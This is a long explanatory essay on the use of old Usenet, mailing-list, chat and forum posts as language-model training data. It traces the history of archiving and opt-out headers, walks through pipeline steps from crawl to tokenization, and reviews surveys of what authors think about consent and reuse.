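# Old Forum and Mailing-List Posts as AI Training Data: Consent, Memorization and Control

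## How a forum post becomes training data

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write by repeatedly predicting what comes next in an enormous quantity of existing text. Developers call this first stage of learning pretraining, and the text a pretraining corpus. Most of that text comes from the web, and some of it is old conversation from Usenet, mailing lists, chat channels and web forums, dating back to about 1980. The participants usually wrote for a small audience and often expected their messages to disappear. Few of them have ever heard from the people who train models on their words. The dispute is about whether they meaningfully agreed to this use, how much of their writing a model stores and can repeat, and what control they have now.

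### The kinds of discussion archive

A discussion archive is a stored, usually searchable collection of messages. Systems differed considerably in who could originally read a message and who held a copy of it.

Usenet had no central server. Universities, companies and internet providers each ran their own and passed messages to one another, sorted by topic into newsgroups. Anyone with access to a participating server could read them. Kantor and Lapsley (1986), in *Network News Transfer Protocol*, a technical specification for moving these messages, compared the system with a mailing list. A mailing list sent a separate copy to each subscriber's mailbox, where the subscriber could keep it for good, whereas a Usenet server kept one copy for all its readers, and its operator deleted old messages to save disk space.

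*Netiquette Guidelines* (Hambridge, 1995), a guide to online manners from the Internet's main standards body, asked members of private mailing lists not to report mail from those lists to a wider audience. But even an open list could have more readers than its subscribers knew of. *TESTIMOLE-CONVERSATIONAL* (Rinaldi, Varvara and Patti, 2026) reports that when organisers launched the Italian-language part of Usenet in 1995, they set up two-way gateways with the major Italian mailing lists to generate traffic. Messages sent to those lists then also appeared on Usenet, whether or not the subscribers who wrote them knew.

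Messages in a live chat channel scroll away, but anyone present can log them, and some communities publish their logs. Ubuntu, a free operating system, has public logs of its support channels. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) included them in *The Pile*, a large corpus they built for training language models.

By Rinaldi and colleagues' count, Italian-language forums overtook Usenet around 2004. A web forum sits on a single server. Its administrator decides who may register, what stays up and for how long, and visitors can often read without an account. A forum can vanish when its owner stops paying for the server, because the owner holds the only full copy. Rinaldi and colleagues give this as one reason they copied so many forums.

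### Why developers want old conversation

People who build corpora are fairly open about why they use this material. Gao and colleagues included the Ubuntu logs for their spontaneous, real-time exchanges, the comment threads of the technology site Hacker News for dialogue and debate on niche topics, and the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange in the hope that models would answer questions better. Rinaldi and colleagues add that much forum talk is one person helping another with a practical problem, often with technical knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere. They also point to the shortage of text in smaller languages. Italian makes up about 2% of Common Crawl, the non-profit archive of web pages from which many corpora start, compared with 44% for English.

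A more recent attraction of old text is that it predates chatbots and so contains none of their output. Developers worry that models degrade when they learn from other models' writing. *AI companies are buying up old books* (Toohey, 2026) describes a firm that pitches printed books from before 2022 to AI laboratories on this basis. A seller of Usenet posts makes the same pitch in *Usenet Corpus 1980 2013* (OwnedByDanes, 2025), promising text with "no AI contamination".

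It is less clear how much the conversations help. These reasons are the compilers' own, and the last comes from people with something to sell. Gao and colleagues found that models trained on their mixture beat models trained on Common Crawl text alone, but they compared whole mixtures, so the result does not show how much the chat logs and comment threads contributed. Forum posts also contain many confidently stated errors, as Rinaldi and colleagues concede.

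### One post, from 1998 onward

In an invented example, Ruth, a nineteen-year-old student, posts to a newsgroup about bicycle repair in March 1998. She explains how she used ammonia to free an aluminium seatpost that had seized in the steel frame of her brother's bike. She mentions in passing that the bike had stood in the shed since he went into a psychiatric ward. Her usual signature at the bottom includes her telephone number, since etiquette guides of the time recommended giving contact details.

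Her university's server accepts the message and offers it to its neighbours. Each neighbour that carries the newsgroup stores a copy and passes it on "until the entire network has seen the message", as Horton and Adams (1987) put it in *Standard for Interchange of USENET Messages*. Each server keeps its copy for as long as its own settings allow. Posters could suggest an expiry date, but Horton and Adams discouraged this unless there was a natural reason, such as the date of a seminar. Ruth could also send a cancel message, but a server that could not carry out the cancellation was not supposed to forward it, so the request might not reach other machines that still held her post.

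Within a day two people reply, and both quote her. Hambridge recommended quoting because a Usenet reply could arrive before the message it answered. Each reply is a separate message under someone else's name, and Ruth has no right to cancel it. Usenet users quoted heavily. When Cyrus Shaoul and Chris Westbury compiled the University of Alberta's *A reduced redundancy USENET corpus (2005-2011)*, they removed quoted passages and any paragraph that occurred more than twice, which reduced the corpus from 30 billion words to 7 billion.

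Companies and enthusiasts have kept old Usenet posts available online. DejaNews built one of the first serious Usenet archives, and Google later based Google Groups on it, as Ernie Smith recounts in Tedium's *Usenet’s Back, Baby. (This Time, The Search Works.)* (2026). Smith was trying out Usenet-Rewind, a newer service that makes more than a billion messages searchable. Vice reported that an enthusiast put online about 2.1 million posts from 1981 to 1991 that had survived in an archive at the University of Toronto.

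Archiving was the first new use of Ruth's message, and asking her would have been easy because her address was in the header and still worked. In the same period, Hambridge told operators of information services to warn people before publishing their statements, even if publishing only meant making them available to other users.

The archive gives the post its own web page. Common Crawl, which has collected pages since 2008, sends a program that requests the page and saves it. The site's owner can block this program. Ruth is not involved, and by now she has graduated and her university email address no longer works. Common Crawl could have asked the archive to contact the people who wrote the posts, but the archive would have had little information for reaching them.

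Some posts become training data without going through the crawl. OwnedByDanes processed a private collection of Usenet posts and licenses it directly for AI training. Rinaldi and colleagues wrote scripts that went through a forum's thread numbers in order and saved every message with its author, date and text. A laptop from 2006 on a home broadband line was enough. Compilers like these handle individual posts with names attached, so they are the last people in the chain who could realistically try to contact an author. If the forum is still running, they could at least post a notice there.

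The next step is cleaning. A web page is mostly menus, buttons and layout code, so a program called an extractor tries to pick out the text. *AICC* (2025), which presents a corpus built with a more careful extractor, reports that extractors often garble or drop code samples and tables, which are common in technical forums. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three widely used extractors over the same pages and put the results through the same filters. Of the pages that survived, 61% survived under only one of the three. On some sites, nearly all the surviving pages did so under a single extractor, so whether a corpus includes an entire forum can depend on an extractor chosen without forums in mind.

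The pipeline that Li and colleagues used scores each page for quality with a small classifier and keeps only about the top 11%. The University of Alberta compilers used cruder rules. They dropped any message under 500 words, which would have excluded Ruth's, and any in which fewer than 90% of the words were English.

Deduplication removes repeated copies. OwnedByDanes compared the unique identifier that every Usenet message carries, which catches the same post stored twice. This method misses Ruth's paragraph where the two replies quote it, because each reply has its own identifier. OwnedByDanes also deliberately kept quoted text to preserve the structure of conversations. Ruth's words can therefore still enter the training data under the names of the people who answered her, even if a filter removes her original post.

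Compilers treat names in different ways. Shaoul and Westbury took the strictest approach and permanently deleted the headers to protect the people who had posted. As a result, nobody using the corpus could have asked those people anything. Rinaldi and colleagues used pseudonymization, replacing each username with a number so that one person's messages stay linked. OwnedByDanes removed e-mail addresses but kept display names, and the sample records also show the domain each person wrote from, which often identifies a university or an employer. None of the cleaning steps that OwnedByDanes lists would catch the telephone number in Ruth's signature.

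Last, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes. "Seatpost" might become "seat" and "post". There can be many more tokens than words. For example, Rinaldi and colleagues' 30 billion Italian words became about 82 billion tokens. The developer who trains on the tokens could still, in principle, ask the compiler where each text came from, but by this stage Ruth's message is a few hundred tokens among billions or trillions.

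### What training does with the text, and why it is hard to undo

Pretraining repeats one exercise a huge number of times. The software gives the model a run of tokens, such as "soak the stuck seatpost in", and the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Here the real next token is "ammonia". If the model gave it probability *p*, the error is −log *p*, which is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. The software then works out what small change to each of the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. In practice it does this for a large batch of passages at once, so the adjustment due to Ruth's post is mixed from the start with adjustments due to text by thousands of strangers. Some text goes through training more than once. Gao and colleagues, for example,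 set the Ubuntu logs, Hacker News and Stack Exchange to go through twice.

A finished model therefore has no record marked with Ruth's name that an engineer could delete. Her post shifted a great many weights by tiny amounts, as did everything else in the corpus. Nobody can subtract her share afterwards, because the software calculated every later adjustment from weights her post had already changed. Even so, models can store some passages well enough to reproduce them word for word. The sure remedy is to remove the post and the replies that quote it from the corpus and train again from the beginning, which no developer will do for one person's request. Methods that need less computation are called machine unlearning, and whether they work is disputed. If the developer has published the weights, later corrections won't reach the copies other people already have.

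### What consent would take

Research ethics and data protection law agree reasonably well on what makes consent valid. The person must know what will happen to her information, be able to refuse without losing something that matters to her, agree to a specific purpose, and be able to withdraw her agreement later. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation includes all four conditions. Consent is not always necessary, in law or perhaps in ethics. Gao and colleagues note that developers typically have no legal duty to get an author's permission before training on a text, and people disagree about whether a public post calls for permission at all. But a claim that the people who wrote old posts consented has to meet these conditions.

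The consent was poorly informed, because nobody in 1998 could have told Ruth about commercial chatbots. Researchers were already training on Usenet, however. Rinaldi and colleagues cite a project that gathered 131 million words from it in February 1995 to build a statistical model of word meaning. A student asking about bicycles is unlikely to have known this. Many users were beginners. Route Fifty's *RFC 1855 is a great base netiquette policy for your agency* (1996) estimated that half of all Internet users had been online for less than a year.

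Posters also had little choice. Posting to a newsgroup meant letting every server copy the message, and anyone who objected could only refrain from posting. Forums had terms of service, but people typically do not read them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and distinguish compliance with a site's terms from consent by the author. They judged that Hacker News met the first standard but not the second, while Stack Exchange and the Ubuntu logs met both. However, they define authorial consent broadly, including cases in which a reasonable person could not have assumed that their text would stay out of uses "such as research". This definition substitutes what an author should have expected for what they agreed to, and using text for research is different from using it in a product that a company sells.

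Consent to a specific purpose has the same gap. Ruth wrote to help people with stuck seatposts. Even if she had accepted archiving so that later cyclists could find her advice, that would not mean she had accepted a licence between a compiler and an AI company. To withdraw her post, Ruth could cancel it, and DejaNews and later Google Groups let authors have their own messages removed from the archive. DejaNews also left out any post with an X-No-Archive header, but authors had to know to add it. None of these measures affected private archives, trained models or quotations in other people's replies.

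Even a developer who wanted to ask for consent now would find it hard. Email addresses from the 1990s have mostly lapsed, and someone who was fifty in 1985 would be past ninety. The dead cannot consent, and the European regulation does not protect their data. Authors who are alive and easy to find may have forgotten what they wrote. Tedium's Smith, for example, came across his own bad song lyrics and an argument about Taco Bell some thirty years later. Some authors were children, who would have needed a parent's agreement, but there is usually no way to tell which, because the headers that Horton and Adams specified have room for a name, an address and an organisation, but not an age.

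Forum posts can also contain information about people who never posted anything. Rinaldi and colleagues assume that forum users obeyed rules against sharing personal information, but acknowledge that sensitive details may still be present. Ruth's brother's stay in hospital is one such detail. Even if a developer found Ruth and she agreed to everything, the corpus would still include his hospital stay without anyone having asked him.

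## What authors were told when they wrote: the record from 1979 to 2020

People who posted to Usenet in 1983 had heard very different things about what would happen to their messages than people who posted in 1998. The surviving documents are technical standards, beginners' guides, press reports and many mailing-list arguments. They are fairly good evidence of what a poster could have known, but much weaker evidence of what most posters did know.

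### Why servers deleted old messages

Usenet's designers expected to have little to store. Steve Bellovin, one of the graduate students who created the system in North Carolina in 1979, recalls in *The Early History of Usenet* (2019) that he predicted one or two messages a day at most. In their public announcement in January 1980, the students predicted "bug fixes, trouble reports, and general cries for help". They did not think of using a long-distance network for hobbies or politics, because they could not see why anyone would discuss such things with a stranger.

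Usenet traffic soon exceeded what the disks could hold. Henry Spencer ran the computers of the University of Toronto's zoology department, which became a Usenet distribution point in 1981. In Salon's *The geeks who saved Usenet* (2002), he remembers that in the first few years a person could read everything new in fifteen minutes each morning, and that even this was too much to keep for long. Operators therefore deleted old messages, which they called expiry. *Internet service accused of privacy violation* (Garfinkel, 1995) reports that a typical server by then had a billion bytes of storage, enough for hundreds of thousands of messages, but so many arrived that organisations usually deleted them after a few weeks.

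The 1983 version of the standard that Horton and Adams later revised hints at how long people thought a message would last. It required that no two messages have the same identifier while either still existed, and recommended waiting at least two years before reusing an identifier, which evidently seemed a safe margin.

But nobody had promised to delete posts. Expiry was routine maintenance, and an operator with spare tape could keep everything. Spencer began saving messages in 1981 because many of them dealt with faults in the Unix operating system, and he thought the university might need the information again. Several other people kept archives but gave up. Posts were also being sold before most of the people who wrote them had heard of the web. In 1992 and 1993, Kent Landfield, who worked for a software company in Omaha, had a side business selling Usenet on CD, at $349.95 a year for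 one disc a month.

Privacy International's *Google buys Deja News' Usenet archive* states that posters in the 1980s and 1990s, many of them students, expected the servers to delete their messages within weeks. That expectation fits how the servers worked, but the source is a later summary based on blogs, a fan wiki and a news report, not on a survey of the people who posted.

Usenet posters knew that outsiders might read their posts. When Bellovin started work at Bell Labs in late 1982, a director three levels above him mentioned having seen his "flames", or angry messages, on Usenet. Still, having a boss read recent posts is much less worrying than having a stranger search for them twenty years later.

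By the mid-1990s, guides for new users warned that posts would be stored. In October 1995 Hambridge told readers that people frequently archived lists and newsgroups, and that readers' words might remain accessible to many others for a very long time. Von Rospach's *A Primer on How to Work With the Usenet Community* was a more official introduction that all new users were supposed to read. The September 1996 version, revised by others, told posters that computers all over the world would store their messages for a long time, "forever on some archive media", and that some readers would quote them without permission. It advised anyone who minded to add a copyright notice.

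Ruth could have read both warnings before she posted about her brother's bicycle in 1998. Beginners often did not read them, and Route Fifty described beginners as slow to grasp the implications of what they did online. Guides from 1995 and 1996 came too late to warn people who had posted in 1984.

### DejaNews and the author profile

DejaNews, a company in San Antonio, received messages like any Usenet server, but it indexed the old ones instead of deleting them. It let anyone search them for free, hoping to make money from advertising. By the time Garfinkel's report on the service appeared in the Boston Globe on 23 October 1995, the company was receiving privacy complaints almost every day.

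Visitors could search by subject or call up an "author profile", which listed every newsgroup where a person had posted and led to the messages. Peter Crone, a graphic designer, had posted three messages that summer, from which anyone could learn that he liked Star Trek and Star Wars. Crone said nobody had ever told him that such a search was possible, and he found it "a little like a phone tap".

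Steve Madere, the company's president, dismissed the complaints. He said a Usenet post automatically goes to tens of thousands of computers, so anyone who worried about privacy afterwards "must have seriously misunderstood what they were doing". Others had kept the messages before DejaNews did. Many schools had years of Usenet on their backup tapes, and Madere claimed that the National Security Agency, an American intelligence service, already had a searchable copy.

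Madere was right about how far a post travelled, but the complaints were about how long it lasted and how easily someone could find it. Posters had understood both well enough. Nearly all of those tens of thousands of copies would normally have been gone in a few weeks.

Amy Bruckman, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a member of its privacy committee, said the profiles troubled her more than the archive did because recording data is one level of invasiveness and correlating it is another. She drew a comparison with Social Security numbers, which make it easy to join up scattered records about one American. The backup tapes, for example, held a great deal, but a person who wanted everything by Peter Crone would have had to find the tapes, get permission to use them, copy them to a disk and search it, whereas a DejaNews user only had to type his name.

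The complaints also came before the most sensitive material was searchable. DejaNews had not yet added newsgroups whose names began with alt, talk or soc, but it planned to do so soon. These included one for arguments about abortion and one where people told stories of sexual abuse.

### The X-No-Archive header

By February 1996, DejaNews was promising that if a poster added the line "X-No-Archive: Yes" to a message's headers, the message would be "excluded from our database forever". Graves (1996), in *Excluding articles from DejaNews*, passed this promise on to Cypherpunks, a mailing list for people interested in cryptography and privacy.

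Graves liked the idea. He expected some people to keep private archives anyway, and a few to search for the header because it marked what others wanted to hide. But he thought it would be enough for the casual privacy that people want in a support group. Timothy May (1996) replied within three hours and disagreed. He wrote that a search engine that left out some articles was misleading its customers, and that he preferred AltaVista, which by his account also indexed the marked posts. He called relying on a header "the security that ostriches have" and said that people who did not want their words to haunt them should say nothing or post anonymously.

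That December Igor Chudov, another subscriber, raised a problem that neither of them had mentioned. He put the header on everything he sent, but a gateway that copied the list to a newsgroup removed it, so DejaNews could not tell from the copies that he objected. May answered that nobody could control what 1,200 or more readers did with a message. Chudov accepted this, and named one person who, he assumed, saved every word he wrote, but still thought it valuable to make archived posts less available, "even to a small degree".

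That seems a fair standard for the header, which met it only some of the time. Quotation was the most common problem, as a long-time Usenet user explains in *X-No-Archive considered pointless*. An archive that respected the marker looked for it only in the headers and the first line of the text. Suppose Ruth had typed it as the first line of her message about the seatpost. A reply might open with "Ruth wrote:", followed by her text with a ">" in front of each line. Her marker would then be on the second line behind a ">", where the software would ignore it, and the archive would keep the reply with her words in it. If she had used a proper header instead, the reply would not have included the marker at all, because newsreaders did not copy such headers into replies.

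To respect Ruth's wish, the person replying would have had to notice the marker and add one to their own message, which would have kept their words out of the archive too. The essay's writer had been told off for not doing this, and mentions an argument that the failure was a milder form of outing someone. The writer was not persuaded, and held that people who post must expect others to quote them. The writer's own server had kept every message since June 2001.

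Many people also found it hard to add a header. In *Google Acquires Deja Usenet Archives* (Grobe, 2001), a newsgroup discussion, Ron Natalie recalled that DejaNews had accepted the marker in the text because programs such as Netscape would not insert it as a header. By contrast, the mailing-list program Mailman checked only the headers when deciding whether to archive a message, according to code included in *Support for X-No-Archive*, a discussion among its developers. That may be why a copy of Salon's article about the people who saved Usenet, posted by Steve (2002) in *Usenet history*, is still in a public list archive although the message opens with "x-no-archive: yes".

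The Internet's standards body adopted a version of the idea in 2009. *Netnews Article Format* (Murchison, 2009) defines an optional Archive header, which can be "yes" or "no". "No" means that the poster does not permit redistribution from publicly accessible long-term archives. It does not cover somebody who keeps a private copy and computes something from it, which is roughly what training a model involves. Because "yes" is also a possible value, a poster who omits the header neither gives nor refuses permission. DejaNews had treated the lack of a stated preference as permission, as most later archives did, and the great majority of posts state no preference. Like robots.txt, the file website owners use to ask crawlers to stay away, the header works only if whoever copies the posts chooses to respect it.

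### Mailing lists that insisted on an archive

Some list owners saw the X-No-Archive header as an attempt to take part without leaving a record. In September 2004, two messages by a subscriber called Lloyd were missing from the archive of internet-history, a list on which many of the network's early engineers reminisce. Joe Touch (2004), who looked after the list, took this for a fault and reposted both messages to get them archived. He then discovered that Lloyd had set X-No-Archive. Touch announced that the list would from then on return any message with that header to its sender undelivered. He thought that posting to a list that had always had an archive amounted to permission to archive the post. He regretted that some people might leave, but saw no sense in a history list with an incomplete archive.

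This was better notice than most posters ever got, because Touch stated the rule openly, told people before they posted again, and left them free to stop. But they had agreed to one archive run by the list itself, and other people made copies. In March 2025 the subscribers found that an outside site, Narkive, had a copy of the list up to about 2019. Haverty (2025), in *Archive of internet-history email (and others)*, asked who owned the messages and what, if anything, everyone had agreed to when they signed up. Jack Haverty was familiar with email archives, having written software in the 1970s that could copy important messages to a searchable store for posterity. He also found Narkive's copy easier to use than the official one.

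### Google's archive

On 12 February 2001, Google announced that it had bought the archive of Deja.com (formerly DejaNews), which held more than 500 million messages going back to 1995. Telepolis' *Culture Clash* describes a user in Seattle who was reading the archive that day, went out for coffee, and came back to find Google's site in its place.

At first Google offered only the messages it had collected itself since August 2000. Some people who had asked Deja to remove their posts saw them reappear. On its help page, which a participant in Grobe's thread copied out, Google said that it would apply Deja's list of removals as soon as it could and that it respected X-No-Archive on new posts. Natalie did not believe that Google respected the header, because a search for "x-no-archive" had produced 157,000 results. Others pointed out that these were messages with the words in the subject line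 or the text. Some must have been discussions of the header, and others may have been posts with the marker in the first line, as Deja allowed, so the figure does not show how many requests Google ignored. Fourteen years later, someone still recalled in a mailing-list post that Google had released marked messages "for a while" (quoted in Warsaw, 2015, *Don't trust X-No-Archive to keep your secrets*).

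In December 2001 Google extended the archive back to May 1981. Most of the oldest material came from Spencer's 141 magnetic tapes, which held 2,056,000 messages and had taken volunteers ten years to read. With these and other donations, Google had about 700 million posts, which it estimated was 95% of everything ever posted to Usenet, Salon reported. People who wrote the early posts could not have opted out, because X-No-Archive did not exist until the mid-1990s. They could ask Google to delete their messages if they heard about the archive and could find what they had written.

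Some took it with good humour. One user of the technology site Slashdot was glad to have changed email address since, and another compared it to walking around with naked baby pictures stapled to one's forehead. Deleting posts from Google would not have removed every copy. Just after the announcement, a stranger downloaded Spencer's whole collection, about three gigabytes, in one night from the Canadian university server that stored it. David Wiseman, who had spent years helping to rescue the tapes, had no idea why.

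For some authors, the best protection was the neglect of the archives. Privacy International notes that Google quietly withdrew the advanced search that had made it easy to find a particular person's posts. Ricker (2020), in *evil umpire?*, described the old DejaNews archive as mostly inaccessible since 2015, a loss for historians that may have kept youthful posts from damaging quite a few careers. A poor search page protects people from a curious employer, but it offers little protection against bulk copying, because a company that sells Usenet text for AI training doesn't need to look anyone up by name.

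### The removal of the UTZOO archive

Spencer's collection is usually called UTZOO, after the University of Toronto's zoology department. The Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, offered it for download until 2020, when it took down the entire collection, some two million messages, after "sustained legal demands" that it redact a set of them. The Internet Archive said in a replacement notice that it wanted to avoid further costs and feared accusations of manipulation if it complied. It did not identify the messages or the person who objected.

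The fear of such accusations makes sense for a historical source, because once an archivist has cut some messages, readers have to trust that the rest are complete. But the outcome suited almost nobody. Researchers lost a convenient copy of two million messages because of a dispute over a fraction of them, and the objector did not get the messages off the Internet. Google Groups still had them in some form, as *Usenet archaeology* notes, and within months Jozef Jarosciak, the enthusiast whose upload Vice reported, had put the collection online again on his own site. Jarosciak believed that an archivist would be negligent not to bring the old groups back to the public. The Internet Archive had left up a list of the files with their checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents, so that anyone with another copy could confirm that it was genuine.

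A single author's demand had closed one archive, but a message remained in circulation despite it. The other authors in the collection had no say in its archiving or its removal.

### Whose views survive

The number of complaints to DejaNews is a misleading measure of how many Usenet users objected to being archived. DejaNews received complaints nearly every day, or a few hundred a year, while the *Primer* put Usenet's readership at up to three million. But Bruckman worried in 1995 that most people using Usenet did not know the service existed, and they could not complain about an archive they had never heard of. The people who did complain in writing were disproportionately confident, technically skilled and fond of arguing.

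The same people were the most likely to know about backup tapes and private archives. Madere's reply is fairly strong against them, because Graves and Chudov both assumed that somebody would keep their messages and posted anyway. It is much weaker against Crone or a beginner in a support group, and beginners far outnumbered Cypherpunks.

The archives lack some of the most useful evidence of objections. People who marked every post to keep it out of the archives, or who had their old posts removed, appear only where others quoted them. Spencer also dropped the groups he considered all talk when he ran short of tape, including an early one on abortion. The surviving posts from the 1980s therefore lean towards technical questions, which gave their authors less to regret.

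Many authors wanted their posts to last. A second Salon (2002) article describes a forum on the online service Delphi that several hundred owners of an obsolete Texas Instruments home computer had used for over a decade. When Delphi closed it in 1998, members tried to recover the old messages and appealed to the company's top management, without success. *Commodifying Usenet and the Usenet Archive* (Hauben, 2002) reports that Usenet users petitioned Deja to protect its archive before the sale, but the company ignored them. Ronda Hauben herself objected to companies treating posts as property, not to the posts being kept, and she noted that Google had begun to put its copyright symbol on them.

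Christopher Jahn made a similar distinction in Grobe's thread. He said he had never understood why anyone used X-No-Archive, since people who did not want to be on the public record should not speak in public. But when another Usenet company, RemarQ, began turning words in people's posts into links to advertising, Jahn demanded that it exclude his posts, and the company did nothing until he sent it a bill.

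## What authors and the public say about reuse: surveys and field studies

Surveys and experiments can reach people who would never have complained to DejaNews. The early ones are about academic research on online conversation, because that was the reuse people argued about before language models.

### Asking permission in a chatroom

*Go Away* (Hudson and Bruckman, 2004) tested how people react when they learn that a researcher is recording them. Amy Bruckman had criticised DejaNews's author profiles when she was a student. For two weeks in March 2003, she and Hudson entered chatrooms on the ICQ network under the name "Chat Study". In some rooms they posted nothing. In others they announced that they were recording the conversation for a study of language, and in some of these they also offered either to leave out anyone who objected or to record only people who volunteered. They stayed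 about five more minutes unless someone threw them out.

The researchers analysed the 137 chat rooms that had a moderator and a live conversation. Moderators threw the researchers out of 29% of the rooms where they kept quiet and 63% of the rooms where they announced themselves. The wording of the announcement made no significant difference.

Some of this hostility was clearly about the interruption. Moderators threw the researchers out 77 times, with the option of giving a reason. In 13 cases they called the message spam or advertising, and in ten they explicitly refused, with replies such as "we dont do studies". Many of the other reasons were insults. Hudson and Bruckman concluded that people in chatrooms generally disapprove of being studied without their consent, but admitted they could not separate dislike of being studied from dislike of being asked. Moderators also don't speak for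 the whole room. The researchers were more likely to be thrown out of rooms with more moderators, as one would expect if a single irritated moderator was enough.

When the researchers let people opt in, 4 out of 766 did, and when they let people opt out, 2 out of 443 did. Almost everyone ignored the question either way, so whether a rule counted silence as agreement or refusal would have decided the outcome for over 99% of people. Moderators also threw the researchers out of 72% of the rooms where people could opt out, so the lack of objections didn't mean that people there were content. A company that cites a low opt-out rate as evidence that its users agree to AI training should have to explain this result.

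### What Twitter users minded

Fiesler and Proferes (2018), in *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics*, surveyed Twitter users in July 2016 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people small sums for short tasks. They received 368 usable responses, and their published figures cover the 268 people who mainly used a public account. Of these 268, 61% had not known that researchers use tweets, 43% believed that researchers were not allowed to use them without permission, and about 65% thought that researchers should not be able to.

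The same people were fairly willing to let researchers use their own tweets. If a university researcher asked to use one, 53% would agree, 14% would refuse, and the rest said it would depend. Only 29% would opt out of all academic research if they could. Evidently, many wanted to be asked first and would then have agreed.

Their comfort also depended heavily on the details of the study:

| How the researchers use the tweets | Uncomfortable | Comfortable |
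|---|---|---|
| Only a computer program reads the tweet | 17% | 53% |
| They analyse it with millions of others | 21% | 53% |
| They quote it anonymously | 26% | 48% |
| They analyse it with a few dozen others | 47% | 29% |
| They use the person's entire Twitter history | 49% | 33% |
| They quote it with the username | 56% | 22% |
| They use a tweet the person had deleted | 64% | 16% |
| They never tell the person | 67% | 17% |

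AI training combines features from both ends of this table. Software processes the post along with billions of others, which bothered few respondents. But nobody tells the author, and a corpus may contain years of one person's posts, including some they have since deleted. The survey therefore does not show how respondents would have felt about training. The questions were also about science, and some respondents would probably have been less favorable if asked about a commercial chatbot. One wrote "if it is for science why not", and others objected to anyone profiting from their ideas.

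Researchers today often accept that a public post is not consent, but study the posts without asking for it. A British Sociological Association case study on forum research points out that people who post for friends and peers have not agreed to let someone collate, analyse and publish what they wrote. *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about teenagers' use of AI companions, is typical. It explains that asking for consent was not practicable at that scale and would have meant contacting many minors about sensitive disclosures. Its researchers left out usernames and paraphrased every quotation so that nobody could find the writer through a search.

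Researchers can ask authors for consent when the collection is small and its authors are reachable. For *FicSim* (2025), a dataset of fan fiction, the compilers wrote to each author, invited them to sign a consent form, and let them withdraw at any time. They also promised not to train models on the stories. This was more than the site hosting the stories required, since its rules already allowed academics to collect information about them.

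### What people delete

Some of the best evidence about forum users comes from what they do with their own posts. Reagle (2023), in *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, measured deletion on three of Reddit's largest advice forums, where people ask strangers about relationships and family quarrels. Of the first thousand posts from March 2022 on each forum, their authors had deleted between 43% and 54% by August, compared with 20% on a group of technology forums. Reagle also followed new posts for a hundred days and found that people did most of their deleting within the first day and week. Even among people using "throwaway" accounts, created for a single occasion and not under their own names, roughly a quarter had deleted their post within about two days.

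In the summer of 2021, before he made these counts, Reagle had used Reddit's messaging system to interview thirty people who had deleted posts. Ten feared exposure, often because anyone who clicked on their username could read everything else they had posted. Nine had got the answer they needed. Others had changed their minds or felt attacked. None mentioned wanting to keep a post up for later readers.

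A deleted post can survive in other people's copies, and most participants who discussed this had not known about the specific services that keep such copies. But of the 23 who said how they felt about it, 16 were unconcerned, four were mildly concerned and three were moderately concerned. They mostly cared about whether somebody could connect the post to them. One thought only a person with "a serious stalker mentality" would go to the trouble.

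These answers are weak evidence about AI training, even though they look reassuring for developers. Reagle interviewed people before ChatGPT existed, and they were imagining an acquaintance or a stalker reading their posts. Only about 7% of the people he contacted replied, and those most upset to hear from a stranger about a deleted post were perhaps the least likely to answer. After one early respondent asked whether he was stalking people, Reagle rewrote his message to make clear that he had not read the posts.

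The deletions themselves are stronger evidence, and show that many people who post in public want the post to be public only briefly, much as Usenet posters could expect when servers deleted messages after a few weeks. But leaving a post up doesn't show that its author is happy for anyone to use it, since many people never return to their posts.

### Surveys about AI training

Many more people object when researchers ask directly about AI training. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 people who develop or research AI and 212 members of the public. Among the public, 90% opposed letting companies train on public data without consent and 4% supported it. Among the practitioners, 64% opposed it and 31% supported it.

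Loakman and Lin discuss this as a result about copyrighted material and the consent of copyright holders, but their question did not mention copyright. They asked whether companies should be able to train models on "publicly available data", such as social media posts, PDFs and YouTube videos, "without explicit informed consent". This wording makes the result more relevant to forum posts than their discussion suggests, but also harder to interpret, because a respondent may have been thinking of a film studio's video or of their own holiday pictures. The question also included no reasons to say yes, such as a better model or the difficulty of finding millions of authors, so respondents could favor requiring consent without having to weigh any drawbacks.

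The sample was not representative either. Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a site where people fill in one another's surveys, and encouraged participants to pass the survey on. Most respondents lived in Europe. These weaknesses would not easily reverse a 90% majority, but the exact figure is not a reliable estimate for any country.

Other polls point in the same direction but have their own problems. *FicSim* cites a 2023 survey by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, in which 96% of authors opposed training on their work without explicit consent. Professional writers sell their text, so they have more to lose than Ruth did when she posted advice on freeing a seatpost.

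A German poll comes closer to the situation of ordinary posters. Hamburg's data protection authority explained in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that Meta planned to start training on the public data of its adult European users on 27 May 2025, and that registered users could object. That August, noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025) reported a Gallup Institute poll of 1,000 Meta users in Germany, in which 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI training. noyb, a privacy campaign group that had sent Meta a formal demand to stop, commissioned the poll to support its legal argument about what users expect. Many of the users who did not want this may also not have minded it much.

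The poll is more informative about whether notices work. Although 73% of respondents had heard of Meta's plans, only 40% of Instagram users remembered the notification in the app and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. Among people aged 16 to 30, only 21% remembered Meta telling them. Meta could at least reach its users through accounts they still had, but nobody can reach most Usenet posters that way.

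### Complaints nobody asked for

A survey question can prompt an opinion the respondent had never held. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, avoided this by collecting what Reddit users had already written about the harms of AI. The researchers, most of them at Google, used a language model to find 575,000 such posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and sort them by topic. The model labelled 8,091 of them as complaints about training without consent. Some users described "horror" at learning that a company was training on their data. Others wrote that opt-out settings were hard to find or reverted to the default after an update.

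That is only 1.4% of the posts; more than 36,000 were about personal information leaking. The category covered artwork and biometric data as well as personal writing. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, about three in ten of the posts selected as AI harms did not belong. Even so, most of these users were clearly complaining about something other than training without consent, probably because they could not see it happening. A chatbot's wrong answers annoy its user immediately, but people usually never find out that their old posts are in a corpus. Bruckman had the same worry about DejaNews in 1995.

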